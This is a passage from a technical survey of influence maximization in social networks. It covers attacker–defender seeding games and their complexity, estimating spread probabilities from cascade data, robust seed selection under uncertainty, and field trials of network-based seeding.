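The attacker can also move first. *Influence Maximization With Deactivation In Social Networks* (Tanınmış, Aras and Altınel, 2019) considers a leader who places seeds under LT and a follower who then deactivates some of them. The best seeds for ordinary influence maximization can be a poor choice here. In the running example with two seeds, *a* and *f* have a spread of 4.25 under LT, compared with 3.5 for *b* and *c*. But if the defender can deactivate one seed, the spread falls to 1.5 for *a* and *f* and to 1.75 for *b* and *c*. The influence of *b* and *c* overlaps, which lowers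 their combined spread but also means the attacker loses less when one of them is deactivated.

Tanınmış and colleagues estimate the follower's best response by solving integer programs over random samples of thresholds. Checking every possible seed set this way works only for very small networks, so they use general search methods for larger ones. *Leader-follower games for influence spread in social networks* also covers the reverse game under LT, in which the leader tries to limit misinformation and the follower tries to spread it.

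### Protect, attack, then block

A defender who has two protections can use both in advance or save one until the attack is visible. In the running example, a defender who uses both in advance can limit an informed attacker to a spread of 1.5 at best. For instance, if the defender protects *a* and *d*, the attacker seeds *f*. If the defender protects only *a* and waits, the attacker can seed *b*, *d* or *f*, but the defender can then block the seed's only outgoing route, which keeps the spread at 1. This assumes that the defender can react before the cascade takes its first step.

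Baggio and colleagues introduced a general version of this three-stage game in *Multilevel Approaches for the Critical Node Problem*. The defender vaccinates some nodes, the attacker infects others, and the defender then protects some of the rest. Infection crosses every edge with certainty.

Even so, the problem is very hard. Instead of looking for a single good choice, as in an NP problem, the defender has to ask: is there a vaccination such that, for every attack, there is a protection that saves at least K nodes? The classes Σ₂ᵖ and Σ₃ᵖ contain questions with two and three such alternating steps. The hardest problems in these classes would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. Nabli, Carvalho and Hosteins (2020), in *Complexity of the Multilevel Critical Node Problem*, classified the full game and its parts:

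| Problem | Undirected, equal costs and values | Directed, equal costs and values | Unequal costs and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best protection after a known attack | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Best attack if no protection follows | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Best vaccination if no protection follows | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Full game | at least NP-hard | at least Σ₂ᵖ-hard | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

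The one easy case arises because a seed in an undirected network infects its whole connected component, so the attacker seeds the largest components. Boggio Tomasaz, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Completeness of Several Fortification-Interdiction Games in the Polynomial Hierarchy*, later proved that the full game is Σ₃ᵖ-complete even when all costs and values are equal.

The game can still be solved exactly on small networks. *Curriculum learning for multilevel budgeted combinatorial problems* (Nabli and Carvalho, 2020) compared three faster methods with the exact algorithm by Baggio and colleagues, using undirected networks and at most three nodes per stage. The two-part method chooses which nodes to vaccinate as if no protection would follow, then solves the rest of the game. The learned method uses a neural network trained on games with gradually larger budgets. The table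 gives each method's average error relative to the optimal number of nodes saved.

| Nodes | Exact algorithm, seconds | Random choices | Two-part method | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29 | 68% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 40 | 241 | 52% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| 60 | 405 | 68% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| 80 | 636 | 55% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 848 | 45% | 2.7% | 49.6% |

The learned method took less than nine seconds even at 100 nodes. One extreme case caused much of its large error at that size, but the error was still 17.8% without that case. The averages leave out networks that the exact algorithm could not solve, which may be the hardest.

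Nabli and Carvalho warn that a fast method may simulate a weak attack and so overestimate how many nodes its vaccination would save against a good one. A defender should therefore test a plan against the strongest attack available, not only the one the planning method produced.

### Other goals and imperfect knowledge

In the running example, the defender's best odds limit the average loss to 1.31 nodes for every possible seed, so the limit holds whatever the attacker wants, even if the game is not zero-sum. But the limit counts all nodes equally. The defender never protects *e*, so an attacker who cares only about that node can always succeed by seeding it.

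Some models give the attacker a different goal. In *Defending Elections Against Malicious Spread of Misinformation* (2018), the attacker chooses advertising channels for false claims, and the defender chooses channels on which to counter those claims. The payoff is the expected number of voters who switch to the attacker's candidate. *Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (2018) uses a double oracle to place monitors against an attacker who has other goals besides maximizing the number of infections.

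An attacker may also be able to direct the spread after it starts, instead of leaving it to chance. Waniek, Michalak and Alshamsi (2018), in *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games*, show that finding the best attack in this setting is NP-complete on general networks but easy on trees, stars and cliques. They found that protecting central nodes was often effective against such attackers.

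Real attackers may not find the best response. Suppose the attacker always seeds the node with the most outgoing edges, which is *a* in the running example. Always protecting *a* would then stop every attack, while defending with the best odds would still lose 1.31 nodes on average. But if the attacker noticed the pattern, the loss from always protecting *a* would rise to 1.75. A defence planned against a simple attacker can still work well against a different one. In experiments by Tsai and colleagues, defences that assumed the attacker used PageRank did nearly as well against a greedy attacker as the best defences tested.

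Errors in the network map can lead to much larger losses. Suppose *f* has 1,000 followers missing from the defender's map, and the edge from *f* to each one transmits with probability 1/2. A defender who relied on the map would protect *a* and expect to lose at most 1.75 nodes, but an attacker who knew about the followers would seed *f* and activate about 500 of them. *Bayesian security games for controlling contagion* (Tsai, Qian and colleagues, 2013) models this as a zero-sum game in which the two sides have different information about the network.

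A defender who can list the possible networks can include every combination of network and attack in the linear program. The resulting cap holds for every network on the list, but it may be much higher than necessary if some of them are unlikely.

A defender may also want to keep the network connected. In *A bilevel critical node detection problem* (Arulselvan, Chinchuluun and Pardalos, 2025), the defender immunizes some nodes before an informed attacker removes others. The defender tries to keep as many pairs of nodes connected as possible in the worst case. Immunized nodes continue to work, unlike nodes that a defender removes to block a cascade.

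## Estimating spread probabilities and choosing seeds when they are uncertain

Most of the methods so far assume the edge probabilities are known. In practice, a planner usually has to estimate them from records of earlier cascades, and the estimates always contain errors. Some errors hardly affect the choice of seeds, while others make the chosen seeds almost worthless.

### What a cascade record shows

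A typical record lists which nodes became active and when, but not which node activated which. Gomez-Rodriguez, Leskovec and Krause (2010) point out in *Inferring Networks of Diffusion and Influence* that bloggers often write about a story without citing where they found it. Similarly, people who fall ill rarely know who infected them.

Under IC, activation times narrow down the possible causes, because a node tries to activate its neighbours only once, one step after it becomes active. Suppose *a* and *f* are the seeds in the running example and *e* becomes active at step 3. Node *f* could have activated *e* only at step 1, so *d* must have activated it. But if *b* and *c* both become active one step before *d*, we cannot tell from the times which of them activated *d*.

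In general, suppose that v becomes active at step t. Let B be the in-neighbours of v that became active at step t − 1, and F those that became active earlier. Every node in F must have failed, and at least one node in B must have succeeded, which has probability

In ∏ (1 − pᵤᵥ) · [1 − ∏ (1 − pᵤᵥ)], the first product is over all u in F and the second is over all u in B.

If v never becomes active, all its active in-neighbours failed to activate it, and the probability of this is the product of 1 − pᵤᵥ over those neighbours. Maximum likelihood estimation multiplies these terms across all nodes and cascades and finds the probabilities that maximize the product.

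*Finding the Graph of Epidemic Cascades* (Netrapalli and Sanghavi, 2012) shows that maximum likelihood estimation of the edge probabilities splits into a separate problem for each node, involving only the edges into that node. Substituting θ = −ln(1 − p) for each edge probability p also makes the log-likelihood concave, so any local maximum is a global maximum.

### Sharing credit among possible causes

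Saito and colleagues maximize the likelihood with an iterative method called expectation-maximization. It starts from a guess for every probability and repeats three steps:

1. For each recorded activation of a node v, use the current estimates to compute P = 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵤᵥ), the probability that at least one node in B succeeds.
2. Give each u in B a credit of pᵤᵥ/P, which is the probability that its attempt succeeded, given that at least one did.
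3. Set the new estimate of pᵤᵥ to the total credit of u for activating v, divided by the number of times u tried.

Suppose the running example's records include 40 cascades in which only *b* tried to activate *d*, with 10 successes, and 40 in which only *c* tried, with 30 successes. In another 20 cascades both tried at once, and *d* became active in 16. If both estimates start at 1/2, then P is 3/4, and each node gets a credit of 2/3 for each of those 16 activations. The two credits add up to more than 1 because both attempts may have worked. After the first round, the estimates are 0.34 for *b*→*d* and 0.68 for *c*→*d*, and they settle at about 0.25 and 0.75.

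Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan proposed a simpler counting method in 2010. It estimates the probability that u influences v by dividing the number of times v followed u by the number of times u was active. When v's activation has several possible causes, each gets either full credit or an equal share. This takes very little computation, but it ignores evidence from other cascades about which of them is more persuasive.

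| Method | *b*→*d* | *c*→*d* |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, full credit | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Counting, equal shares | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Expectation-maximization | 0.25 | 0.75 |

No method can separate the two edges' probabilities if *b* and *c* always try together. With 16 successes in 20 joint attempts, the data fit equally well if both probabilities are 0.55 or if one is 0.8 and the other is 0. A planner who will always activate both nodes can ignore the difference, but it matters a great deal to one who can seed only *b*. *Scalable Learning of Independent Cascade Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2020) therefore aims to predict accurately which nodes become active, even if some estimated parameters are wrong.

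*Knowledge Discovery from Growing Social Networks* (Saito, 2009) reports tests on two real social networks in which all edges had the same probability. The estimates were very accurate and identified the most influential nodes much better than four standard heuristics. But estimating one shared probability is far easier than estimating a separate one for every edge. A later version of the method also estimated time delays, and its estimates showed that topics spread through blogs at different speeds.

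### Recovering an unknown network

Sometimes the planner doesn't know the edges either. If v becomes active soon after u in many cascades, there is probably an edge from u to v. NetInf, an algorithm by Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, uses this idea to look for the network that best explains the recorded times. It assumes that exactly one node activated each non-seed node, so every cascade forms a tree. Finding the best network is NP-hard, but a simplified version of the objective has diminishing returns, so NetInf can add edges greedily with an approximation guarantee. In tests it found more than 90% of the edges.

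Such methods need many cascades. *Submodular Inference of Diffusion Networks from Multiple Trees* (2012) compared several of them on 500 cascades of links among 1,000 news sites and blogs. One earlier method did very badly because there were too few cascades.

Netrapalli and Sanghavi calculate how many cascades are enough to identify the d in-neighbours of a node v under IC in a network of n nodes. Maximum likelihood finds them reliably once v has become active on the order of d² log n times. On trees, a greedy method needs only about d log n activations, and no method can do substantially better than this in general. For ten in-neighbours in a network of a million nodes, that is about 1,400 activations for maximum likelihood and 140 for the greedy method, ignoring constants. If v becomes active in only 1% of cascades, the planner needs 100 times as many cascades as activations. A list of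 v's likely contacts reduces the number needed, because the size of the list replaces n in the formula.

The ignored constants can be large. The analysis assumes that the probabilities on the edges into any node add up to less than 1 − α, for some positive α, and the bound for maximum likelihood contains a factor of 1/α⁷. The running example doesn't meet this condition, because the probabilities on the edges into *d* add up to 1.

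The order of activations also matters. A method that looked only for statistical dependence between activation times, ignoring their order, would link *b* to *c* in the running example, because both can activate *d*. Netrapalli and Sanghavi prove that such methods recover an undirected version of the network, with an extra link between any two nodes that share a target.

When recorded times are too unreliable to show the order in which nodes became active, the planner may know only which nodes did. *Learning Graphs from Noisy Epidemic Cascades* (2019) shows that the links of an undirected network can still be recovered. For 1,000 nodes with at most five neighbours each and a 10% spread probability per edge, recovery takes roughly a million cascades according to the paper's formula. The running time grows as n⁸, where n is the number of nodes.

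### When good predictions do not lead to good seeds

A planner might skip estimating edge probabilities and learn σ directly from past campaigns, each recorded as a seed set and the number of nodes it activated. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) show in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* that choosing seeds with the learned function can fail even when the function predicts σ very well.

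Their result concerns maximum coverage, a special case of influence maximization. The greedy algorithm guarantees 63% of the maximum if it can evaluate any set. Coverage is also learnable: a reasonable number of random sets with known values is enough to predict the values of most new sets drawn in the same way accurately. Yet no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the maximum from that many samples, however they are drawn and however much computing time it has.

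The proof constructs a network with one good group of k nodes hidden among many bad ones. Nodes in the good group reach mostly different items, so all k together are very valuable, while nodes in a bad group overlap heavily, so the later ones add little. The network also contains "masking" nodes, which together cover everything that the groups cover. A small sample contains only a few nodes from any group, and the construction gives a few good nodes exactly the same value as a few bad ones. A large sample almost certainly contains enough masking nodes to hide the difference. An algorithm therefore cannot tell from the samples which group is good, although it can use them to predict the value of similar samples.

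The guarantee returns if overlap between the nodes' contributions is limited. A function has curvature c if every node adds at least 1 − c of its individual value even when all the other nodes are already in the set. Balkanski and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then use samples to achieve nearly (1 − c)² of the maximum, by estimating how much each node adds on average to a random sample. With a curvature of 0.2, that is nearly 64%.

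Spread often has a much higher curvature. In the running example under IC, *d* has a spread of 1.5 as the only seed but adds just 0.25 when all the other nodes are seeds. The curvature is therefore 5/6, and the guarantee is below 3%.

The impossibility result applies to records that contain only totals. Records of which nodes became active, and when, contain much more information. Spaeh and colleagues cite algorithms that infer the network from such records and then choose seeds.

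### Small errors near the critical point

Suppose a network consists of two separate groups of 500,000 people. Within each group, an active person has about a one in 500,000 chance of activating any other person, and so activates about one other on average. If the true average is 0.9, a single seed leads to about ten active people in expectation. If it is 1.1, a single seed leads to about 15,500, because it has an 18% chance of starting a cascade that reaches 18% of the group.

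A planner with one seed who estimates each group's average at 1, give or take 10%, cannot choose well between the two groups. The chosen group's true average may be 0.9 and the other's 1.1, in which case the seed achieves less than 0.1% of the best possible spread. A defender with the same estimate could not tell whether one compromised node is a minor problem or a disaster.

In *Robust Influence Maximization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) use this construction to prove that uncertainty of order 1/n in each edge probability can reduce the best guaranteed share of the optimum to order log n/n. In the example, picking a group at random would achieve about half of the optimum on average. But with √n groups of √n nodes each, even random choices guarantee only a share of order log n/√n.

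The errors are so damaging here because all the errors within a group are in the same direction. If each edge's true probability were equally likely to be 10% above or below its estimate, independently of the other edges, the expected spread would be exactly the same as if every estimate were correct. He and Kempe (2016), in a paper also called *Robust Influence Maximization*, point out that independent random errors with a known distribution never change the problem, because they become part of the random activation process. But real errors are often shared, for example when one part of the population is harder to observe.

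### Seeds that do well under every plausible setting

Both papers try to choose seeds that come close to the optimum whatever the true parameters are. Let θ stand for one plausible setting of all the probabilities, and S*_θ for the best k seeds in that setting. The aim is to maximize the robust ratio

ρ(S) = min over θ of σ_θ(S) / σ_θ(S*_θ).

Suppose the planner of the running example has one seed and knows only that *a*→*b* and *a*→*c* share a probability somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, the best seed is *b* or *c*, with a spread of 1.75, compared with 1.35 for *a*. At 0.9, the best seed is *a*, with a spread of 3.85. Seeding *a* therefore guarantees at least 77% of the optimum, while seeding *b* guarantees only 45%.

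Chen and colleagues give every edge its own interval of possible probabilities. Their algorithm, LUGreedy, runs the greedy algorithm once with every probability at its lowest value and once with every probability at its highest, then keeps the seed set with the larger spread at the lowest values. If α is that spread divided by the spread, at the highest values, of the seeds from the second run, the robust ratio is at least α(1 − 1/e). The planner can compute this guarantee after choosing the seeds, but the choice may be poor. In the example above, LUGreedy picks *b* or *c*, because they do better than *a* at the lowest values.

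Chen and colleagues tested LUGreedy with 50 seeds on Flixster, a film-rating site where earlier researchers had estimated influence probabilities from an average of 318 observations per edge. Even with that many observations, the intervals had an average width between 0.26 and 0.30, because they had to be correct for tens of thousands of edges at once. On the two versions of the network, α was only about 0.04 and 0.08. They also searched for bad cases, and found plausible settings in which the seeds had about 12% and 20% of the spread that greedy achieved when given the setting.

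More observations narrow the intervals, but the number needed to guarantee a given accuracy in advance is impractically large. If every estimated probability is within δ of the truth, the estimated spread is within mnδ of its true value, where m is the number of edges and n the number of nodes. The resulting formula requires about 10¹⁸ observations per edge for 50 seeds and an error of 10% in a co-authorship network of 15,233 researchers and 62,774 directed edges.

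Far fewer observations are enough in practice, especially if the planner collects them on the edges that matter. In one Flixster network, raising α to 0.8 took an average of 77,318 observations per edge when the planner observed all edges equally often. It took 33,033 when the planner repeatedly ran cascades from the current best seeds and observed the edges those cascades tested, much as an online seeder does. When the planner observed only the edges leaving the seeds, α never rose above about 0.12, because the edges further away remained uncertain.

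### A short list of models and extra seeds

He and Kempe instead start from a finite list of candidate models. The models may come from cascades on different topics or in different months, or from different assumptions about how influence spreads, and one list can contain both IC and LT models.

In the strict version of this problem, with exactly k seeds, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a 1/n^(1−ε) fraction of the best robust ratio. This remains true if the algorithm may use almost ln N times as many seeds, where N is the number of models. The proof again uses set cover, with one model for each item. In an item's model, only the nodes for subsets that contain the item can activate others, and each of them activates the same huge group. Seeding the nodes for k subsets that cover every item therefore activates the group in every model, while seeds that miss an item reach almost none of the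 group in that item's model.

With slightly more seeds the problem becomes manageable. He and Kempe adapt SATURATE, the algorithm that Krause and colleagues used to place monitors against an adversary. Their version caps the ratio achieved in each model instead of the harm averted in each scenario. With βk seeds, it guarantees at least (1 − 1/e)ρ* − γ, where ρ* is the best robust ratio for k seeds, γ is the chosen precision, and

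β = 1 + ln N + ln(3/γ).

For five models and γ = 0.05, β is about 6.7, so the guarantee compares 67 seeds with the best ten.

This approach does not carry over to intervals. He and Kempe prove that under IC the worst setting puts every probability at one end of its interval, so the list of models is finite, but it has 2ᵐ entries. As Chen and colleagues object, the guarantee would then require too many seeds to be useful. For the co-authorship network, β would be above 43,000, so even a one-seed problem would require more seeds than there are researchers.

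Methods simpler than the adapted SATURATE can fail badly. Suppose there are two possible models and we can choose two seeds. One hub activates 100 nodes in the first model and none in the second, and another hub does the reverse. Two other nodes each activate one follower in both models. Seeding both hubs is almost optimal in either model, and the adapted SATURATE achieved a robust ratio of 0.985. A greedy algorithm that maximizes the robust ratio directly achieved only 0.038, because neither hub alone improves the worst case. Optimizing for each model separately and keeping the best result achieved 0.029.

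The three methods hardly differed on real data. He and Kempe built five networks from Twitter posts on different topics, such as the Haiti earthquake and US politics, and six from links between news sites and blogs in different months. With exactly k seeds, SATURATE was slightly ahead. With 50% more seeds, all three methods did at least as well in every model as k seeds chosen for that model alone. The same nodes were apparently influential in most of the networks. Seeds chosen only for the climate topic all lay in the dense core of the network, while the robust seeds included a few in outlying clusters that were active on other topics.

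These results look much better than those for Flixster, mainly because they assume a different kind of uncertainty. Intervals allow a worst case in which every edge near the chosen seeds is weak and every edge elsewhere is strong, which real networks may never resemble. A short list of models rules out such cases, but its guarantee is worthless if no model on the list is close to the truth. He and Kempe also tested intervals, using 12 sampled settings for each network. SATURATE was clearly better than the simpler methods only when the intervals were very wide, with each probability between zero and twice its estimate. They knew of no efficient way to find the worst setting for a given seed set, so the true worst case may be worse than the one they measured.

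*Robust Influence Maximization for Hyperparametric Models* (2019) assumes that a few shared parameters determine all the edge probabilities, so the worst case is taken over these parameters rather than over each edge probability separately.

Even when the probability of each edge is known exactly, the correlations between edges may not be. *Correlation Robust Influence Maximization* (2020) keeps these probabilities fixed and chooses seeds to maximize spread under the worst possible correlation. In the running example, the worst case for *a* is that *b*→*d* is live only when *a*→*b* is not, and *c*→*d* is live only when *a*→*c* is not. The cascade then never reaches *d*, and the spread of *a* falls from 2.66 to 2. No other single seed has a worst-case spread above 1.5, so *a* remains the best choice.

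## How well the two models predict real diffusion

There are three ways to test IC and LT against real diffusion: whether they predict which nodes become active, whether they predict how large a cascade will be, and whether the seeds they recommend do better than others. A model can fail one test and pass another. Suppose a planner assumes that every edge in the running example has probability 1/2 when the true value is 1/4. The planner predicts a spread of 4.05 for the seeds *a* and *f*, but their true spread is 2.89. They are still the best pair.

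### Recorded cascades on Flixster and Flickr

In *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization*, Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan (2011) checked the edge probabilities that researchers usually assume against recorded cascades. They used data on 13,000 users of Flixster and 14,800 users of the photo site Flickr. A cascade consisted of friends rating the same film one after another on Flixster, or joining the same interest group on Flickr. They kept a fifth of the cascades for testing and used the rest to estimate IC probabilities by expectation-maximization. In each test cascade, the people who acted before any of their friends counted as the seeds.

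The learned probabilities predicted cascade size best overall, although they underestimated large cascades. On Flixster, giving every edge a probability of 1% worked only for small cascades. Two other common assumptions are that each edge's probability is drawn at random from 10%, 1% and 0.1%, or that it equals one divided by the number of edges into its target. On Flixster, both nearly always predicted a very large spread, so they were accurate only for the few cascades that were large.

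The assumed probabilities also led to different seeds. Of the 50 seeds chosen with learned probabilities on Flixster, at most six also appeared in any one set chosen with assumed probabilities. On Flickr, none did. But randomly changing each learned probability by up to 20% replaced only six of the 50 seeds on either site.

Goyal and colleagues then compared IC and LT, both fitted to data, with their own method, credit distribution. When someone acts, the friends who acted earlier share the credit and pass some of it back to those who acted before them. To predict cascade size, the method averages the credit a seed set receives for each person's recorded actions, then adds up these averages across the network. On Flixster, it predicted the size of 67% of test cascades to within 30 people, compared with 46% for IC and 26% for LT. On Flickr, LT was more accurate than IC, so neither standard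 model was consistently better.

The seeds selected under IC were poor even with learned probabilities. The first seed selected on Flixster was a user who had rated only one film, which 20 friends then rated. Expectation-maximization therefore gave all 20 edges a probability of 1, and IC predicted a spread of 499.6, while credit distribution predicted 1.08. The IC seeds had rated 30 films on average, compared with 167 for the average user. By the credit-distribution estimate, they would have done worse as seeds than the users with the most contacts.

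Nobody ran a campaign with these seeds, and evaluating them with credit distribution favours the seeds that were selected with it. Still, one cascade is very weak evidence that someone is influential. The problem is more in the estimates than in the rules of IC, and confidence intervals would have revealed it, because the interval for an edge observed only once is very wide.

Recorded cascades also limit all three methods, because friends may rate the same film without influencing each other. They may have similar tastes or have seen the same advertisement. A model fitted to such data can predict who will rate a film and still greatly overestimate how many ratings a new seed would cause.

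### Most online cascades are tiny

Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues (2011), in *Everyone's an Influencer*, followed 74 million cascades started by 1.6 million Twitter users. The largest cascades tended to start with users who had many followers and had been influential before, but predictions of which particular user or link would start a large cascade were unreliable. Goel, Watts and Goldstein (2012), in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*, studied seven online settings and found that the vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the seed.

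These findings are compatible with IC. If a seed has 20 neighbours and each edge has a probability of 1%, the cascade stops at the seed 82% of the time. Even a correct model does not make individual cascades predictable, because σ is an average. In the running example, *a* has a spread of 2.66, but its cascade activates no other node a quarter of the time and reaches all four of the others about 9% of the time. Bakshy and colleagues concluded that marketers should seed large numbers of people, so that the results average out. They also found that if highly influential people cost more to recruit, people of average or below-average influence were often the most cost-effective seeds.

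The shapes of large cascades are harder to explain. In *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016) analysed a billion sharing events on Twitter. Some popular items spread mainly through one huge broadcast, others through long chains of people, and many through a mixture of the two. A simple contagion model with a low infection rate, run on a network with a few large hubs, reproduced several of their findings but not this variety of shapes.

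### When some people are more persuasive than others

Many IC experiments give every edge the same probability. Aral and Dhillon (2018) argue that this conflicts with evidence from real networks, where people differ in how strongly they influence others and how easily others influence them. These traits can also cluster, so influential people may mostly know one another. Aral and Dhillon therefore base each edge's probability on the product of the sender's influence and the receiver's susceptibility.

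Suppose *a* in the running example is not very persuasive, so *a*→*b* and *a*→*c* each have a probability of 0.2, while *b*→*d* and *c*→*d* each have 0.8. The average over all six edges is still 1/2. The best single seed is now *b* or *c*, with a spread of 2.2. A planner who assumed 1/2 everywhere would seed *a*, whose spread is only 1.84.

Aral and Dhillon tested eight such patterns on six artificial and six real networks, under both IC and LT, using TIM to choose up to 100 seeds. Seeds chosen with standard assumptions produced 21.7% less spread on average than seeds chosen with the correct pattern. The two sets shared only 19.8% of their members. Seeds chosen with the correct pattern had fewer contacts than those chosen by assuming that probabilities were constant or depended on degree, and their contacts were more likely to know one another.

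This was a simulation in which one version of IC or LT served as the truth. Aral and Dhillon assigned the traits artificially rather than measuring them in these networks. The 21.7% is therefore the loss from using the wrong version of a model, and does not measure how well the right version would predict real behaviour.

### Field trials

Field trials can show whether a way of choosing seeds works in practice, but most large trials have tested simpler rules than maximizing spread under IC or LT.

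| Trial | Sample | Seeds | Model used to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, Malawi | 200 villages | Two farmers per village | Thresholds of about one or two contacts |
| Vitamins and chlorine, Honduras | 32 villages | Friends of random people | None |
| Maternal and child health, Honduras | 176 villages | Friends of random households | None |
| Raffle and vaccination, India | 734 villages | People named as good at spreading news | None |
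| HIV prevention, Los Angeles | 713 young people | Peer leaders chosen by an algorithm | IC with uncertain probabilities |

In Malawi, Beaman and colleagues trained two farmers in each village in pit planting, a way of growing maize that retains water. In a quarter of the villages, government advisers chose the farmers as usual. In the others, the researchers simulated one of three versions of a threshold model and trained the pair with the largest predicted spread. In the first, farmers need to learn from about two people, so the best pair usually consists of two central farmers with contacts in common. In the second, one person is enough, so the second farmer is usually further from the center of the network. The third also requires two contacts, but uses the distance between homes in place of the real network.

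After three years, at least one farmer besides the seeds had adopted the method in 85% of villages with two central seeds, 73% of villages in each of the other two simulated groups, and 54% of villages where advisers chose the seeds. The adoption rate was 11% with two central seeds and 7.5% with the advisers' choices, but that difference could be due to chance, as could the differences between the three simulated groups. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for using the network to choose seeds than for any particular threshold.

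The trial also tested the models' predictions. If one contact were enough for a farmer to adopt, the simulations predicted some adoption by the second year in 85% of the villages where advisers chose the seeds, but it occurred in 42%. The two-contact model predicted less than half for these villages. For villages with two central seeds, it predicted 70%, and the actual figure was about 67%. But IC with low edge probabilities could also explain why the method failed to spread in many villages. Beaman and colleagues argue that farmers talked about the method often enough to make this unlikely, but they acknowledge that reinforcement is hard to distinguish from other explanations.

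After one year, farmers who knew one of the two trained seeds were 1.7 percentage points more likely to know how to plant in pits than farmers who knew neither. For farmers who knew both, the difference was 6.2 points. Under IC or LT with equal edges, a second contact adds no more than the first, so the difference should have been at most 3.4 points. The estimates are too imprecise to rule that out, but they suggest that the second contact reinforced the first.

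### Seeding the friends of random people

Seeding a random friend of each randomly chosen person finds well-connected nodes in the same way as acquaintance immunization. *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues) tested this method in Honduras by giving seeds information and coupons to pass on. Compared with random seeds, nominated friends increased the use of vitamin coupons (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 17.9%) but had no significant effect on the use of chlorine coupons.

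In the later, much larger Honduran trial, Airoldi and Christakis (2024, *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*) provided 22 months of health counselling to between 0% and 100% of households in each village. They chose the households either at random or by nomination, and measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices among all 24,702 participants.

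For 34 of the 117 outcomes, nomination matched the effect of treating everyone with a smaller share of households than random choice required, by an average of 7.4 percentage points. This average excludes the outcomes for which nomination did no better. Among people in untreated households, Airoldi and Christakis found an advantage of 1.47 points across 113 outcomes, and it was larger when they treated only a small share of the village.

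Knowledge spread more easily than practices. *From Chatter to Action* (Larson, Lewis and Rodríguez, 2018) found a similar difference in rural Uganda, where information spread by straightforward contagion but the behaviour it encouraged did not. The IC model may therefore describe the spread of news better than the spread of new behaviour.

Two studies in India also support using social ties to choose seeds. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, asked villagers who would be good at spreading news. In their vaccination trial across 521 villages, 22% more children received vaccines each month when the seeds were the people villagers had named than when the seeds were random. Alexander, Forastiere and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms for seeding social networks can enhance the adoption*, report that network-based targeting substantially increased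 adoption of a health intervention in urban India, partly by increasing it among people who were not seeds.

### A trial that used independent cascade

Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues (2021) tested an IC-based algorithm in *Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth Experiencing Homelessness*. The algorithm uses survey data from only part of the network and chooses peer leaders who should do well across a range of possible edge probabilities. The trial compared it with choosing the most popular young people and with using no peer leaders.

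Condomless anal sex, an important risk factor for HIV, fell significantly in the group with algorithm-chosen leaders compared with the group with no leaders. Choosing popular leaders had no significant effect. This is encouraging for IC, but a significant result for only one method does not show that the two methods differ. The trial also measured behaviour, not how the cascade spread, so the algorithm-chosen leaders may have succeeded for reasons outside the model, such as being more persuasive.

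### Getting more from each experiment

These trials are imprecise because each village provides only one result, however many people live there. Random choice can also produce better-connected seeds than nomination, as it did in three of eight comparisons in the trial by Kim and colleagues. In *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks*, Chin, Eckles and Ugander (2018) therefore ignore which strategy a village was assigned to and calculate how likely each strategy was to choose that village's seeds.

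Let A(s) and B(s) be the probabilities that two strategies choose the seed set s, and D(s) the probability that the experiment chooses it. If y is the number of people who adopt, the difference between the strategies is the average over all villages of

y · [A(s) − B(s)] / D(s).

Each village now provides evidence about both strategies. Chin and colleagues prefer a version that also rescales the weights to average 1 for each strategy, which reduces the noise.

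Suppose that many copies of the running example each have one random seed, and we want to estimate the average spread if the seeds had been chosen by nomination instead. In nomination, a random node names one of the nodes it shares an edge with, in either direction. It names *d* with probability 1/4 and *f* with probability 1/12, whereas random seeding picks each with probability 1/6. Copies seeded at *d* therefore count one and a half times, and copies seeded at *f* count half. Under IC, the weighted average spread is 1.65, slightly less than the 1.69 for random seeds, because *d* and *e* have many chances to be named but reach few other nodes.

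In simulations by Chin and colleagues, the method's standard error was 39% to 55% lower than that of a simple comparison between the two groups of villages. The simple comparison would need about three to five times as many villages to be as precise. The method can also evaluate nomination using data from experiments that chose seeds only at random.

Chin and colleagues applied it to two such experiments. In 150 Chinese villages, they estimated that nomination would have lowered the share of households buying weather insurance by 4.4 percentage points, from an average of about 45%. In 28 American schools with an anti-bullying programme, they estimated that it would have led to about 0.1 more reported conflicts per student. Randomization tests gave p-values of 0.10 and 0.08, so the evidence that nomination would have been worse is weak, but neither experiment gave evidence that it would have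 helped.

One possible explanation is that surveys ask about friendship when some other relationship matters more. Influential people may also be harder to persuade. Finally, the people whom others name most often, like *d* and *e* in the running example, may not talk to many others.

The method cannot easily evaluate seeds chosen by greedy selection under IC. In a village of 28 households, random seeding would pick any given set of six households about once in 377,000 attempts, so the data would almost never include the greedy set. A planner could instead evaluate a randomized version that usually picks high-ranked seeds but sometimes picks lower-ranked ones.

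### Is a good ranking enough?

Supporters of IC and LT can reply that the models only need to rank seed sets correctly. If they overestimate every spread by the same factor, greedy selection still selects the same seeds. Small random errors also do little harm, as the 20% changes on Flixster and Flickr showed. Even choosing many different seeds need not reduce the spread much, as Erkol and colleagues found for adaptive degree.

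The defence is weaker when the errors favour certain kinds of nodes. On Flixster, learned IC overestimated the influence of people with short records. In the simulations by Aral and Dhillon, standard assumptions ranked well-connected people too highly. A model that ignores reinforcement may also place seeds too far apart.

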